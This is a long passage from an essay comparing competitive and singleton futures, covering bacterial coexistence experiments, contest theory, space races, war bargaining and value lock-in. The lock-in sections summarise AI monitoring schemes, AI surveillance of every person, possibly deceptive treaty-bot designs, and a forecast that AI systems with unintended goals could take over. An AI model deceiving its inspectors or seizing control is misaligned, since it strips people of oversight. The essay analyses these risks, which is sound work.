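Yet many species share the same surroundings. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many kinds of plankton can live in the same open water when they all need the same scarce nutrients. Under Hardin's principle, competitors can coexist if they occupy separate niches (using different resources or places), if each does better when it is rare, if they are partly isolated, or if conditions change before one displaces the others.

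Hutchinson notes that the principle assumes a system that settles into equilibrium, and that most objectors seem to think real systems never do. If a lake suits one species in May and another in July, neither may have time to take over. But a species that did better on average over the year would still tend to win eventually, so changing conditions may only delay exclusion.

### Three experiments with bacteria

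In an experiment published in 1998, Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew a common bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in small containers of broth. They shook some containers and left the others still. Every population started from a single type of cell. Within three days the still containers held several new types, while the shaken ones held only the original. The variety in the still containers lasted for the ten days of the experiment.

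Unshaken broth has several niches. The smooth type lives in the liquid, while the wrinkly spreader forms a mat on the surface, where it gets more oxygen. The review *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* explains that the fuzzy spreader, which at first seemed to live at the bottom, forms rafts at the surface that repeatedly sink and form again. Shaking makes the broth uniform, which destroys the separate niches.

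Rainey and Travisano then took ten populations that had already diversified and used samples of each to start new populations in still and shaken containers. Over the next two weeks, the populations in still containers stayed diverse, while those in shaken containers rapidly lost their variety. The researchers also added each type to a population of each of the others, at about one cell in a hundred. In five of the six pairings, the rare type increased its share. Part of the reason is that a wrinkly mat sinks when it gets too heavy, so the wrinkly type loses its advantage once it becomes common.

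Isolation can also preserve variety, as biologists at Stanford and Yale showed in 2002 with three strains of *E. coli*. As in rock–paper–scissors, each strain beats one rival and loses to the other. One strain makes a poison that kills the vulnerable strain but not the resistant one. The vulnerable strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance makes it harder to take in nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the poisoner, because it does not have to carry the genes for the poison.

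The team grew the strains together for a week, or about 66 generations, and moved a sample to fresh food every day. For some samples, they pressed a plate of bacteria onto velvet and then pressed a new plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the pattern of patches. All three strains survived in large numbers on these plates, with patches of one strain slowly displacing patches of another. In shaken flasks, the resistant strain took over, and the vulnerable strain and the poisoner became too rare to detect. The same thing happened on plates when the team scrambled the patches by pressing each plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which showed that the mixing made the difference rather than the liquid. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, found that movement can help such competitors coexist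 as well as endanger them.

The third experiment has run much longer, since 1988. Researchers keep twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks and every day move about 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that nine of the twelve populations each split into two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. They did so with one main food and no separate places to live, conditions that seem as if they should lead to complete exclusion.

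In the best-studied population, one lineage grows faster on glucose. The other survives better after growth stops and can feed on acetate, a waste product the bacteria release as they grow. The bacteria therefore created the second niche themselves. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* adds that both lineages kept evolving for more than 14,000 generations, and no third strain appeared that could replace them both.

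Two evenly matched lineages might coexist for a while only because neither has won yet. This is unlikely in the longest-lasting cases, according to *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, because new mutations took over within each lineage much faster than either lineage displaced the other.

Other experiments have not found the same pattern. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions how general stable coexistence is. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports no coexisting lineages in several kinds of microbe after up to about 3,000 generations. That may have been too short, since new lineages in the *E. coli* experiment took an average of about 16,000 generations to appear.

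Competitors often do better when they are rare, but usually not by enough to save the one that is losing. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) took helpful mutations from the early years of the *E. coli* experiment and competed pairs of strains at different starting proportions. In about 80 per cent of pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and it usually shrank as the strain spread. One reason is that a fast-growing majority uses up the glucose sooner, which leaves less time to pull ahead. But they identified only two pairs in which the advantage became a disadvantage, which is necessary for lasting coexistence. In most of the others, the leading strain would still win, though it would typically take hundreds of generations longer.

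### A small disadvantage, repeated

Values could meet the same fate as Hardin's slower depositor. Suppose people with one set of values hold a tenth of all resources, and living by those values makes their holdings grow 1 per cent more slowly per period than everyone else's, in the sense that they are multiplied by a number 1 per cent smaller. After t periods, the ratio of their holdings to everyone else's is

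(0.1 / 0.9) × 0.99ᵗ

After 500 periods, their share has fallen from 10 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. Starting with half of all resources instead of a tenth would only delay the fall below 0.1 per cent from about 470 periods to about 690. Halving the disadvantage would double the time this takes.

The niches that protect bacteria may not protect values. A religious order that ran the best hospitals in the world would have a niche, but the niche would protect its faith only if nobody could run such hospitals without that faith. If atheists could copy the hospitals, the order might disappear even though the world would still have good hospitals. Being rare may even be a handicap for a set of values. If its followers favour one another, as in Bostrom's example of a self-enforcing moral code, each of them does better when there are more of them.

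Selection on human values seems weak at present. Assadi notes that some political constitutions and many features of world religions have lasted without any obvious competitive advantage. Brian Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) mentions one of the few clear exceptions, that Catholicism forbids birth control while the Shakers, a Christian sect, forbade having children at all. Weak selection today is limited reassurance, because a disadvantage too small for historians to notice could still be decisive over a million years.

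### Why patient agents might keep their values

The arithmetic assumes that people with different values keep behaving differently while they compete, but a patient hobbyist could invest like a striver until the competition ended. Tomasik discusses a more general version of this argument, which Carl Shulman made in 2012 and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made in 2013. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves both need resources first, so if both look far enough ahead, they will compete in the same way. Selection acts on behaviour, so it would favour neither.

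Christiano explains why this has rarely happened in the past. Animals and most people act on short-term goals, so those who like helping others help them now and those who like power pursue it now. People are also bad at passing on their values. A foundation meant to last for generations has to hire new staff, who bring their own values. Agents that planned well and could design successors who shared their aims would have neither problem. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience.

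Shulman applies this to a race to settle distant galaxies, between a civilisation that wants to create happy lives and one that only wants to expand. The first could use the same self-copying probes as the second, but add an instruction to start creating happy lives after the race. Shulman suggests storing the instruction might slow the probes by only a trillionth, which would put them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. In the earlier arithmetic, a disadvantage of a trillionth per period would reduce a 10 per cent share to 9.99 per cent after a billion periods. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach. Both sides might burn many resources to go faster, but that would leave both with less and wouldn't favour either side's values.

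This is a good reply to the claim that competition must eliminate everything except the desire to expand, but it applies only to values that can be satisfied later. Someone who mainly wants to enjoy music and friendship during their own life cannot put that off for a billion years, and Christiano himself expects narrow preferences about one's own life to die out eventually. Their loss would remove much of what people now care about.

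Patience does not favour good values over bad ones either. If patient altruists start with 1 per cent of resources and patient fanatics with 3 per cent, and everyone else's share falls to zero, the fanatics end up with three-quarters of all resources.

Tomasik thinks some altruism would probably survive, but expects it to remain a minority value. Much present altruism comes from emotions that selection could remove. Companies and states also plan carefully, and he doubts that caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace rich people and companies that plan well over shorter periods. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would also be as patient as any altruist. He expects cooperation between powerful agents to last because it benefits both sides, but is less sure that compassion will last for animals and others who can offer nothing in return.

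Tomasik's best guess is that the long-run balance between selfishness and altruism will resemble the balance among powerful people today, partly because he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change. Equally convincing arguments for the opposite conclusion, he thinks, are often easy to construct. This caution seems reasonable, but it applies to his guess too, because today's powerful people are mortal and cannot copy themselves, and the dispute is about what happens when those limits disappear.

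### The cost of faithful successors

If Shulman and Christiano are right, an agent's values would no longer affect how well it competed. This requires agents to be able to pass on their values using almost no time or resources. Digital minds could do this by copying themselves exactly. But competitors also need better designs, and a mind with a new design would not be an exact copy. An agent that cared about preserving its values would have to test the new mind before trusting it, whereas one that was happy for any capable successor to inherit its power could skip the tests.

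If these tests make careful agents grow 1 per cent more slowly per period, and those agents start with a tenth of all resources, their share falls below 0.1 per cent after 500 periods, as before. Patience does not help, because the tests slow their growth while they are competing.

The reckless agents would not preserve their values either. Their successors would want many different things, and selection could then act on those differences. Selection also somewhat favours agents that copy themselves faithfully, since more of their descendants resemble them. Agents might therefore end up copying themselves with moderate care, which would still let their values drift. If each generation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a particular value, the chance that the value lasts for 1,000 generations is about 37 per cent. This drift would wear down fanatical aims as well as good ones.

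History provides some support for this, because the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe. But the evidence is weak, because open societies also gain from better science and trade, and no society has ever been able to copy its members' values exactly.

The burden of testing depends on how quickly designs change. If technology stopped improving, an agent could keep the same design for ever and would have nothing new to test. But selection would also have more time to act, and Assadi suggests that digital minds might eventually lose features they no longer needed, as whales have lost their feet. The end of technological change might therefore make it easy to preserve whichever values had survived until then.

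### Which conditions would hold between civilisations?

The conditions that preserve different methods are not always the ones that preserve different ends.

| Condition | Different methods | Different ends |
|---|---|---|
| Separate niches | Preserved while there are several good ways to make a living | Preserved only if a method does not work without its ends |
| Advantage to the rare | Often preserved, since a scarce skill earns more | Doubtful, since common values bring more allies |
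| Isolation | Partly preserved, though messages can carry designs | Preserved if outsiders cannot invade or persuade |
| Changing conditions | Preserved until technology stops improving | Protected from selection for a while, but redesign lets them drift |
| Patience | Not preserved, since everyone invests alike | Preserved if they can wait |

Isolation is the condition that space most clearly provides. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, around twenty times as long as recorded history, and a fleet would take longer. Civilisations on opposite sides would be like distant patches on the unmixed plates. Powers that shared one solar system would be far less isolated, since light travels from the Sun to Neptune in only about four hours. Weapons and ideas could reach all of them quickly, so their situation would be closer to the shaken flask.

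Even great distances would not stop copying. A civilisation that discovered a better engine could send the design to others at the speed of light. The others would probably adopt it, especially if they feared neighbours who already had. Trade in inventions could have a similar effect, though it also rewards specialisation and so might create new niches. If physics allows only a few best ways to turn a star's energy into useful work, mature civilisations might all end up with similar machines.

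Similar machines could serve very different purposes. A hundred patient powers might build identical probes and factories while each plans a different future. Conversely, a civilisation might contain thousands of kinds of worker, as specialised as the bacteria that live on glucose and those that live on acetate, all working only to make it grow.

The theories in the previous section value variety in lives and experiences, which neither kind of difference guarantees. While the patient powers were competing, their inhabitants might all live in much the same way, because every power would be putting almost everything into growth. The powers' different ends would affect those lives only once it was safe to put less into growth, which might never happen if a power that did so could always be attacked.

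## How much would competition waste?

Powers that can never safely stop competing also use up resources in the contest to win them, through racing, arming, fighting or guarding. Economists call this loss dissipation. A singleton would avoid much of it, but would have drawbacks of its own.

### The standard model

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Several rivals spend resources to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Nobody gets their spending back. If one rival spends x, the others spend y between them, and the prize is worth V, the first rival's expected gain is

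V × x / (x + y) − x

Each rival keeps raising its spending as long as one more unit brings in more than one unit of expected prize. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, shows that n equal rivals all stop at the same point, where each spends

(n − 1)V / n²

Together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, so two rivals burn half of it and ten burn 90 per cent.

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends 25, each expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. A rival that cut its spending to 20 would expect only 24.4, and one that raised it to 30 would expect 24.5, so neither has a reason to change. Yet if both spent 1, each would still have an even chance of winning and would expect to gain 49. The result is the same if the rivals divide the prize in proportion to their spending, as two powers might if each armed itself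 to get a larger share of some territory.

The model assumes that the rivals are equally strong, that each cares only about its own expected gain, and that the spending benefits nobody. The last assumption is sometimes false. Firms racing to develop a drug may waste effort duplicating each other's work, but the world still gets the drug.

Real people tend to spend more than the model predicts. In the median experiment reviewed in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013), they spent 72 per cent more. Two equal rivals who overspent by that much would together waste 86 per cent of the prize's value instead of 50 per cent. But the model is better at predicting what raises or lowers spending. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that most of these predictions hold, including that weaker contestants get discouraged.

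Selection could increase the waste. Suppose one of the two rivals doubled its spending to 50. Its expected gain would fall from 25 to 16.7, but its opponent's would fall to 8.3. If survival depends on doing better than the opponent, the extra spending helps the rival survive. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, find that with n rivals, this kind of selection multiplies each one's spending by n/(n − 1). In Tullock's contest, even two rivals then spend as much between them as the prize is worth.

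Unequal strength reduces the loss. If one of two rivals must spend nine times as much for the same amount of force, Corchón's formulas imply that each spends 9 competing for a prize worth 100. The total loss is 18, compared with 50 between equal rivals, and the stronger rival wins nine times in ten. The result is the same if each unit of the defender's force counts for nine of the attacker's. Adding weak rivals may not change the loss, because if two equal powers are competing, a third that must spend twice as much for the same force will stay out.

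Secure property removes the contest, because rivals can no longer win anything by spending. An agreed division does the same if everyone expects it to last. The two equal rivals could take 50 each, but each would need assurance that the other was not secretly preparing to take more.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Property would be hardest to secure at the edge of an expanding civilisation. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a wave of settlers who land at "oases" such as stars, build colonies, and launch "seeds" to found new ones further out. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, and that an empty oasis belongs to whoever arrives first.

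Suppose each colony at the frontier launched a thousand seeds and two of them survived to found colonies. The number of frontier colonies would double every generation. Some settlers could give up part of that growth for speed, by launching earlier or flying further before landing. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would continue until an average of only one seed from each colony survived, leaving no more growth to give up.

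Settlers at the frontier would therefore spend almost all their resources on staying there. A colony would grow until further growth was no longer worth the delay, then turn nearly all its capital into seeds at once. It would also spend enormous resources on protecting them. If the risk of destruction is the same over every stretch of the journey, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million seeds that are twice as hard to destroy, so a colony would be willing to put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed.

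Hanson compares the result to a wildfire. The settlers use up whatever allows fast growth and leave slower resources, such as most of a star's light, almost untouched. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Much of the loss would therefore be resources that the first settlers left unused. Slower waves of settlers with different aims might use them later, and Hanson lists these waves as perhaps the most serious omission from the model. A second wave travelling at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ ≈ 0.49.

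The computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would need to model it to be sure. The paper also leaves out agreements between colonies. In Hanson (2008), *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, and the 1998 result describes what happens if they don't coordinate.

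### How much is speed worth?

Later work suggests that expansion might use far fewer resources. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation could launch probes towards every reachable galaxy with modest amounts of energy and material. Hanson's selection effect requires many generations of settlers, each making a fairly short journey. If most probes flew directly to their destinations, there would be few generations for selection to act on.

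Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asks what happens if speed is the main aim. Suppose a civilisation can convert matter perfectly into energy. It makes probes from a fraction f of its mass and uses the rest to accelerate them. Their speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is then

√(1 − f²)

If half the mass goes into probes, they travel at 87 per cent of light speed. If a tenth of it does, they travel at 99.5 per cent, but there are a fifth as many. Further gains in speed are tiny, and collisions with dust and gas eventually prevent them. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at about 96 per cent of light speed.

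This exposes a limit to Tullock's model, in which rivals can spend half the prize on winning it. Two powers confined to one solar system cannot spend half of the reachable universe in the first race for it, because they do not own it yet. They could waste everything in their solar system and still lose almost nothing compared with the whole prize, provided that somebody survived to settle the rest. Rivals could waste a large share of the universe only if they kept competing as they spread, or fought over what they had settled.

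The race could also be one-sided. If both groups can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send slightly faster probes to all the same places, so the weaker group gains nothing by racing. If plans are secret, the weaker group might win a few targets by surprise. Once both sides can reach the highest practical speed, a group may launch huge numbers of unreliable probes, each with a small chance of winning a target, which could use up any amount of resources.

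Haste doesn't always help. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes to a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The other group would need 361 years if it launched directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches faster probes.

Both models' results depend on how fast probes can go and how many resources extra speed takes. In Hanson's model, the speed of light makes property hard to enforce at the frontier, and settlers burn their resources because using more still gains them ground. If probes could get close to their top speed using few resources, burning more would mostly gain nothing, apart from the lottery tickets. Sandberg's finding that expansion need not waste much also depends on a very strong defender's advantage. He assumes that nobody can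 profitably take a settled system, because its owners could destroy its resources before the invader got them. If attackers could capture systems intact, every owner would have to keep devoting resources to defence.

### Would better verification prevent war?

War between settled powers could destroy far more than the first race, but the losses also give both sides a reason to avoid it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes two states that must divide $100 and would each lose $20 by going to war. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than $30, which makes it puzzling that they would ever fight.

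One reason is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If both sides were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they knew. But a weak state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and a strong one may hide its strength so that it can attack by surprise. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 didn't simply ask Russia and Britain whether they would fight. A state unwilling to fight has good reason to say it will. Mobilising an army is more convincing, but it makes war more likely.

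*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) implies that two equal rivals who overrate the effect of their own spending will spend less on the contest. So overconfident powers might waste less on weapons but be more likely to use them.

Reliable inspections would reduce the danger from private information but not remove it. Inspectors can count weapons more easily than they can measure a population's willingness to bear losses, and a state may fear that they will find weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Distance would make this worse, because a report from a power 100 light years away would describe the forces it had a century ago.

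Fearon's other main reason is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. Suppose two states have an even chance of winning today, but both know that one will soon be certain to win. The declining state can fight now for an expected $30. If it waits, the rising state can demand everything, because the declining state would then expect to lose money by fighting. The rising state could promise to leave it $40, which both would prefer to war, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Inspecting each other's forces would not help, because the two sides already agree on every number in this example.

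Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives this mechanism more weight. He argues that private information explains less than many scholars think, and that disputes over things that can't be divided are also commitment problems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to a race for superintelligence and treats inability to commit as the larger danger. A state that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage has a strong motive to attack first.

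Verification would help more if it covered future behaviour as well as present weapons. A rising power might let the declining power inspect the design of its machines, to show that they would enforce the promised division even after the rising power no longer wanted them to. The declining power would then have less reason to attack. Treaty bots are meant to provide this assurance, but as before, inspectors may fail to detect a deceptive design.

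Even at peace, rivals would waste resources on weapons. Fearon takes each side's strength as given, but if stronger states get better bargains, each has a reason to arm before it negotiates. Two equal powers might between them spend half of the disputed resources on weapons without ever fighting, as in Tullock's model. To prevent this, they would have to agree to limit weapons or to divide the resources without regard to strength, and either agreement would need enforcement.

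Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* raises the related worry that a power which valued expansion for its own sake could start a wasteful space race. It says this is unlikely, because the other powers could demand verifiable commitments before letting that power leave the solar system. Sandberg agrees that timing matters, since nobody can enforce new rules on settlers who have travelled too far away. Carrying out threats would also cause losses, which depend on how many powers there are.

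### What a singleton would waste

A singleton has no equal to race against, but it must still prevent challenges, which we can treat as very unequal contests. If a rebel needs 99 times as many resources as the authority to field the same force, then in Tullock's model the two sides together use up resources worth about 2 per cent of what the rebel hopes to win. Policing may take more than this if the authority has to guard against many possible rebels, or cannot tell who they are. The authority may also need loyal enforcers in every distant settlement, because orders from the centre could take millions of years to arrive.

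People inside a singleton might also compete to control it. Ten equally strong factions would waste 90 per cent of what they hoped to gain, just as ten independent powers would. Value lock-in would remove this reason to compete, because nobody has a reason to fight over goals that nobody can change. This argument for lock-in does not require the locked values to be especially good. To avoid this waste, a self-revising singleton would have to make its decisions in ways that money and force could not easily influence. Factions in a locked singleton might still compete over offices and favours.

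A singleton may also be slower to expand, especially if it first holds a long moral debate, and galaxies would keep moving out of reach while it waited. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that we could still affect about 20 billion galaxies. Ord (2020) estimates in *The Precipice* that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of our potential. That is about four galaxies a year, so a delay of 10,000 years would lose only two parts in a million. If we kept losing the same fraction of what remained each year, it would take about 3.5 billion years to match the loss from a contest in which two equal rivals used up half of everything.

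Ord's figure covers only what moves out of reach. Stars also burn their fuel while we wait, but this loss is slow too, since a star like the Sun lasts about 10 billion years. Civilisation as a whole loses almost nothing by waiting a year, but a competitor that waits may lose every galaxy its rival reaches first. Powers that agreed not to launch early could wait with almost as little loss as a singleton.

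Sandberg cites an earlier argument that using resources too early, rather than waiting, could lose a factor of 10³⁰, but this figure should carry little weight here. The argument is that computers need less energy to erase information in a colder universe. If that were right, rivals who used their energy early to stop others from taking it would waste nearly all of it. But Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel made a strong objection in 2019. They argued that the calculation is mistaken because computers can already get rid of waste information without relying on the cold of space.

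The largest loss under a singleton might be deliberate. Its founders might want space to remain untouched, or might care only about a pleasant life in our own galaxy, which would leave nearly all of the 20 billion galaxies unused. In a world with several powers, anyone who wanted the rest could settle it, unless the others stopped them. Whether unused galaxies are a waste depends on one's values, because someone who treasures an untouched universe would say the settlers were wasting it.

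### Waste compared with values

These losses differ enormously in size:

| Source of loss | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Delay of 10,000 years | 0.0002% of reachable resources |
| Delay of a million years | 0.02% of reachable resources |
| Policing a rebel who pays 99 times as much for force | 2% of what the rebel could win |
| Two rivals, one paying nine times as much for force | 18% of the prize |
| Two equal rivals | 50% of the prize |
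| Ten equal rivals | 90% of the prize |
| Settling only our own galaxy | More than 99.99% of reachable resources |

The contests destroy a share of the prize, so the loss to civilisation depends on how much is in dispute. If powers have secure claims to 95 per cent of all resources, ten equal rivals who fight over the remaining 5 per cent will destroy only 4.5 per cent of the total.

On a linear view, a tenfold loss from waste matters as much as a tenfold lower chance of good values. Suppose a singleton keeps 95 per cent of all resources but has a 5 per cent chance of using them well. If using them badly has no value, its expected value is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 per cent of the maximum. A competitive world that kept 9.5 per cent of resources would be equally good if it had a 50 per cent chance of using them well. If bad values led to great suffering instead, it would be better for a cruel power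 to waste its resources. On a bounded view, the same tenfold loss of resources might hardly matter.

The chance of good values is also much harder to estimate than the loss from an ordinary contest. Forethought's estimate of the share of people today who would end up strongly committed to the right values ranges from one in four to one in a million, a factor of 250,000. Going from no waste to ten equal rivals fighting over everything changes the result by only a factor of ten.

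## Would a singleton keep good values, stagnate or decay?

A singleton's savings on weapons would be worth little if it had bad values or lost its good ones. Past governments are a poor guide to how long a singleton's values could last, because mortal people ran all of them and nearly all had rivals.

### Can values stay fixed?

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and let it defend itself, it could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not predict that anyone will set up such an institution.

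The institution would need an exact record of its values. Writing is too limited, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. With AGI, the founders could store whole minds for the institution to consult about new cases. These might be copies of human brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant.

Digital storage can protect such a record almost perfectly. Suppose a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of an error falls to 0.03 per cent. With eleven copies it is less than one in a billion. This assumes that errors are independent. A meteor could destroy all the copies if they were kept in one place, so they need to be far apart.

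But minds that run a world must keep learning about it, and learning might change what they want. Error correction cannot prevent this, because the change would not come from a computing error. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest keeping an untouched copy of the original mind. For a hard decision, the institution would start several fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. It would often reset the systems doing everyday work to a tested state. Supervisors that had learned less, and so had less chance to drift, would check those systems' work.

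A majority vote among copies corrects only random drift. If some argument would persuade every copy to abandon the original values, the vote would not stop the change. The institution could still protect itself by keeping the argument from its systems or, in the extreme, by halting philosophy and technology altogether. There is therefore a fairly strong case that the institution could remain stable on Earth for a million years, but it might have to stagnate to do so.

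The institution would also have to prevent rebellion. Coups often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and loyal machines would do neither. The essay considers assigning an AI system to watch each person. It estimates that in 2022, about $10 an hour would rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. Watching eight billion people would then cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's output at the time. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and at the slowest of those rates the total would fall below $20 trillion in two decades. Much less surveillance might be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

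Several things could still end the lock-in. Powerful aliens might arrive, though probably not for billions of years. A software weakness might let someone attack every part of a centralised system at once. It may also be too hard to make AI systems reliably pursue their designers' goals. In that case, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI systems with unintended goals to take over, so that failure would not restore an open future. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, but they admit they cannot rule out every source of drift.

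That estimate is more plausible for an institution willing to stop thinking about ethics than for one that keeps inquiring. If moral reflection eventually leads all minds to the same conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different values.

### Would a dictator find the right values?

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictatorship had a good chance of producing a nearly ideal future. On this view, the dictator would use superintelligent advice to work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and bring it about.

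Great wealth gives this hope some support. Suppose a ruler spends x on private pleasures and y on doing good, and values the result at

100 ln x + y

where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit of private spending is worth 100/x to the ruler and an extra unit of good is worth 1, so private spending stops at 100. A ruler with 200 units would give away half, and one with a billion would give away almost everything. Even a weak wish to do good could end up directing most of the universe's resources.

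But private wants may not level off like this. A ruler might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or shrines in their own image. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. This is weak evidence that wealth doesn't automatically make people generous, since a billionaire is very poor compared with the owner of a galaxy.

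A generous ruler might be attached to a particular cause and not want to hear that something else matters more. Most people probably don't want to act on the results of unlimited reflection. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of ethical thought they would give the money to strangers instead, but few people would cancel the present for that reason. A dictator might likewise be unwilling to hand the galaxy over to values that seem alien now, even if they suspected that reflection would lead them to those values.

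Good advice would help only if the ruler asked for it. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. A dictator could choose AI advisers the same way. Human advisers might be worse, because people whose careers or lives depend on a ruler have strong reasons to flatter.

Reflection could also lead sincere people to different conclusions. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* models moral views as random walks on a plane. The expected distance between two views then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing pulls the views towards the truth, which the optimistic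 readers would dispute.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such a pull would be enough. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so far from what people now want that a ruler could learn them and not care, or avoid learning them. If there are none, each person's conclusions will depend on where they started and how they chose to reflect. Even two utilitarians who cared only about pleasure might disagree about which possible experience was best, and each might then think the other's ideal world had lost most of its possible value.

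The optimistic view is right only if every step succeeds. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that open-ended reflection would lead a ruler to the right values, a 30 per cent chance that the ruler would undertake it, and a 50 per cent chance that they would then act on the result. The chance of a good outcome by this route is then 7.5 per cent. Someone more confident about moral truth could reasonably raise the first figure, but the ruler would be no more willing to reflect or to act on the result.

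### Stability without rivals

Caplan begins his argument that a world state could safely stagnate by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. In extracts published on Econlib (2005) from the chapter that became *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he writes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is bound to be brief or these regimes just failed to solve a problem that others might solve.

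He is concerned with succession. A totalitarian state needs each new leader to believe in the system, but while freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously far behind. A world state would not face that choice.

Japan is a smaller-scale example of how isolation lets a state do without a useful technology. *AGI and Lock-in* recounts that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, then adopted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

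Life extension could remove the problem of succession for human leaders, as Assadi notes, and a machine-run order need never face it. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which *AGI and Lock-in* cites, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because coups, revolts and wars end most reigns first. This suggests that rulers who didn't age would also need loyal forces and no foreign enemies to stay in power. It doesn't refute Caplan, whose concern is what successors believe rather than how long each leader lasts.

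Automation therefore makes Caplan's stable tyranny more plausible, but it weakens his reason for expecting the tyranny to stagnate. Rulers with machine soldiers and no successors could allow new ideas without risking their power. But they would still have reason to suppress ideas if they feared an argument might change their machines' values.

One reader of Caplan's post on Econlib replied that a world state would also have no foreign enemies, the usual excuse for a would-be despot to take extraordinary powers. That might make a democratic world government slower to become despotic, although despots can find enemies at home. It wouldn't help once a despot had taken over.

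### Would a singleton rot?

Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?* describes a kind of decay that can happen even if no one dies. He observes that many complex systems get worse as they adapt. When programmers add features to a large program, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another, and each change makes the next one harder. Eventually the owners usually discard it and write a new one. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall.

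Some systems keep improving even though their members decay. Industries with many competing firms continue to innovate, and life on Earth has kept spreading into new environments. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like an open industry or a single ageing firm, but does not answer. The worry is that nothing outside a singleton could replace it when it decayed.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson extends the worry to machines. He thinks people who imagine an eternal superintelligence ruling the universe with unchanging values have not thought enough about rot. Backups could restore the superintelligence's original values, but they would also restore its original methods, which were designed for a world that had since changed. A singleton might therefore keep its values perfectly while becoming steadily worse at acting on them.

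Stagnation could protect against this rot. Hanson notes that the designers who say they have stopped rot mostly work on small, simple systems in stable environments, or spend enormous effort on redesign. A world state that suppressed change would have a stable environment, at least until something unexpected happened. A singleton that kept inventing things and settling new galaxies would have far more to adapt to.

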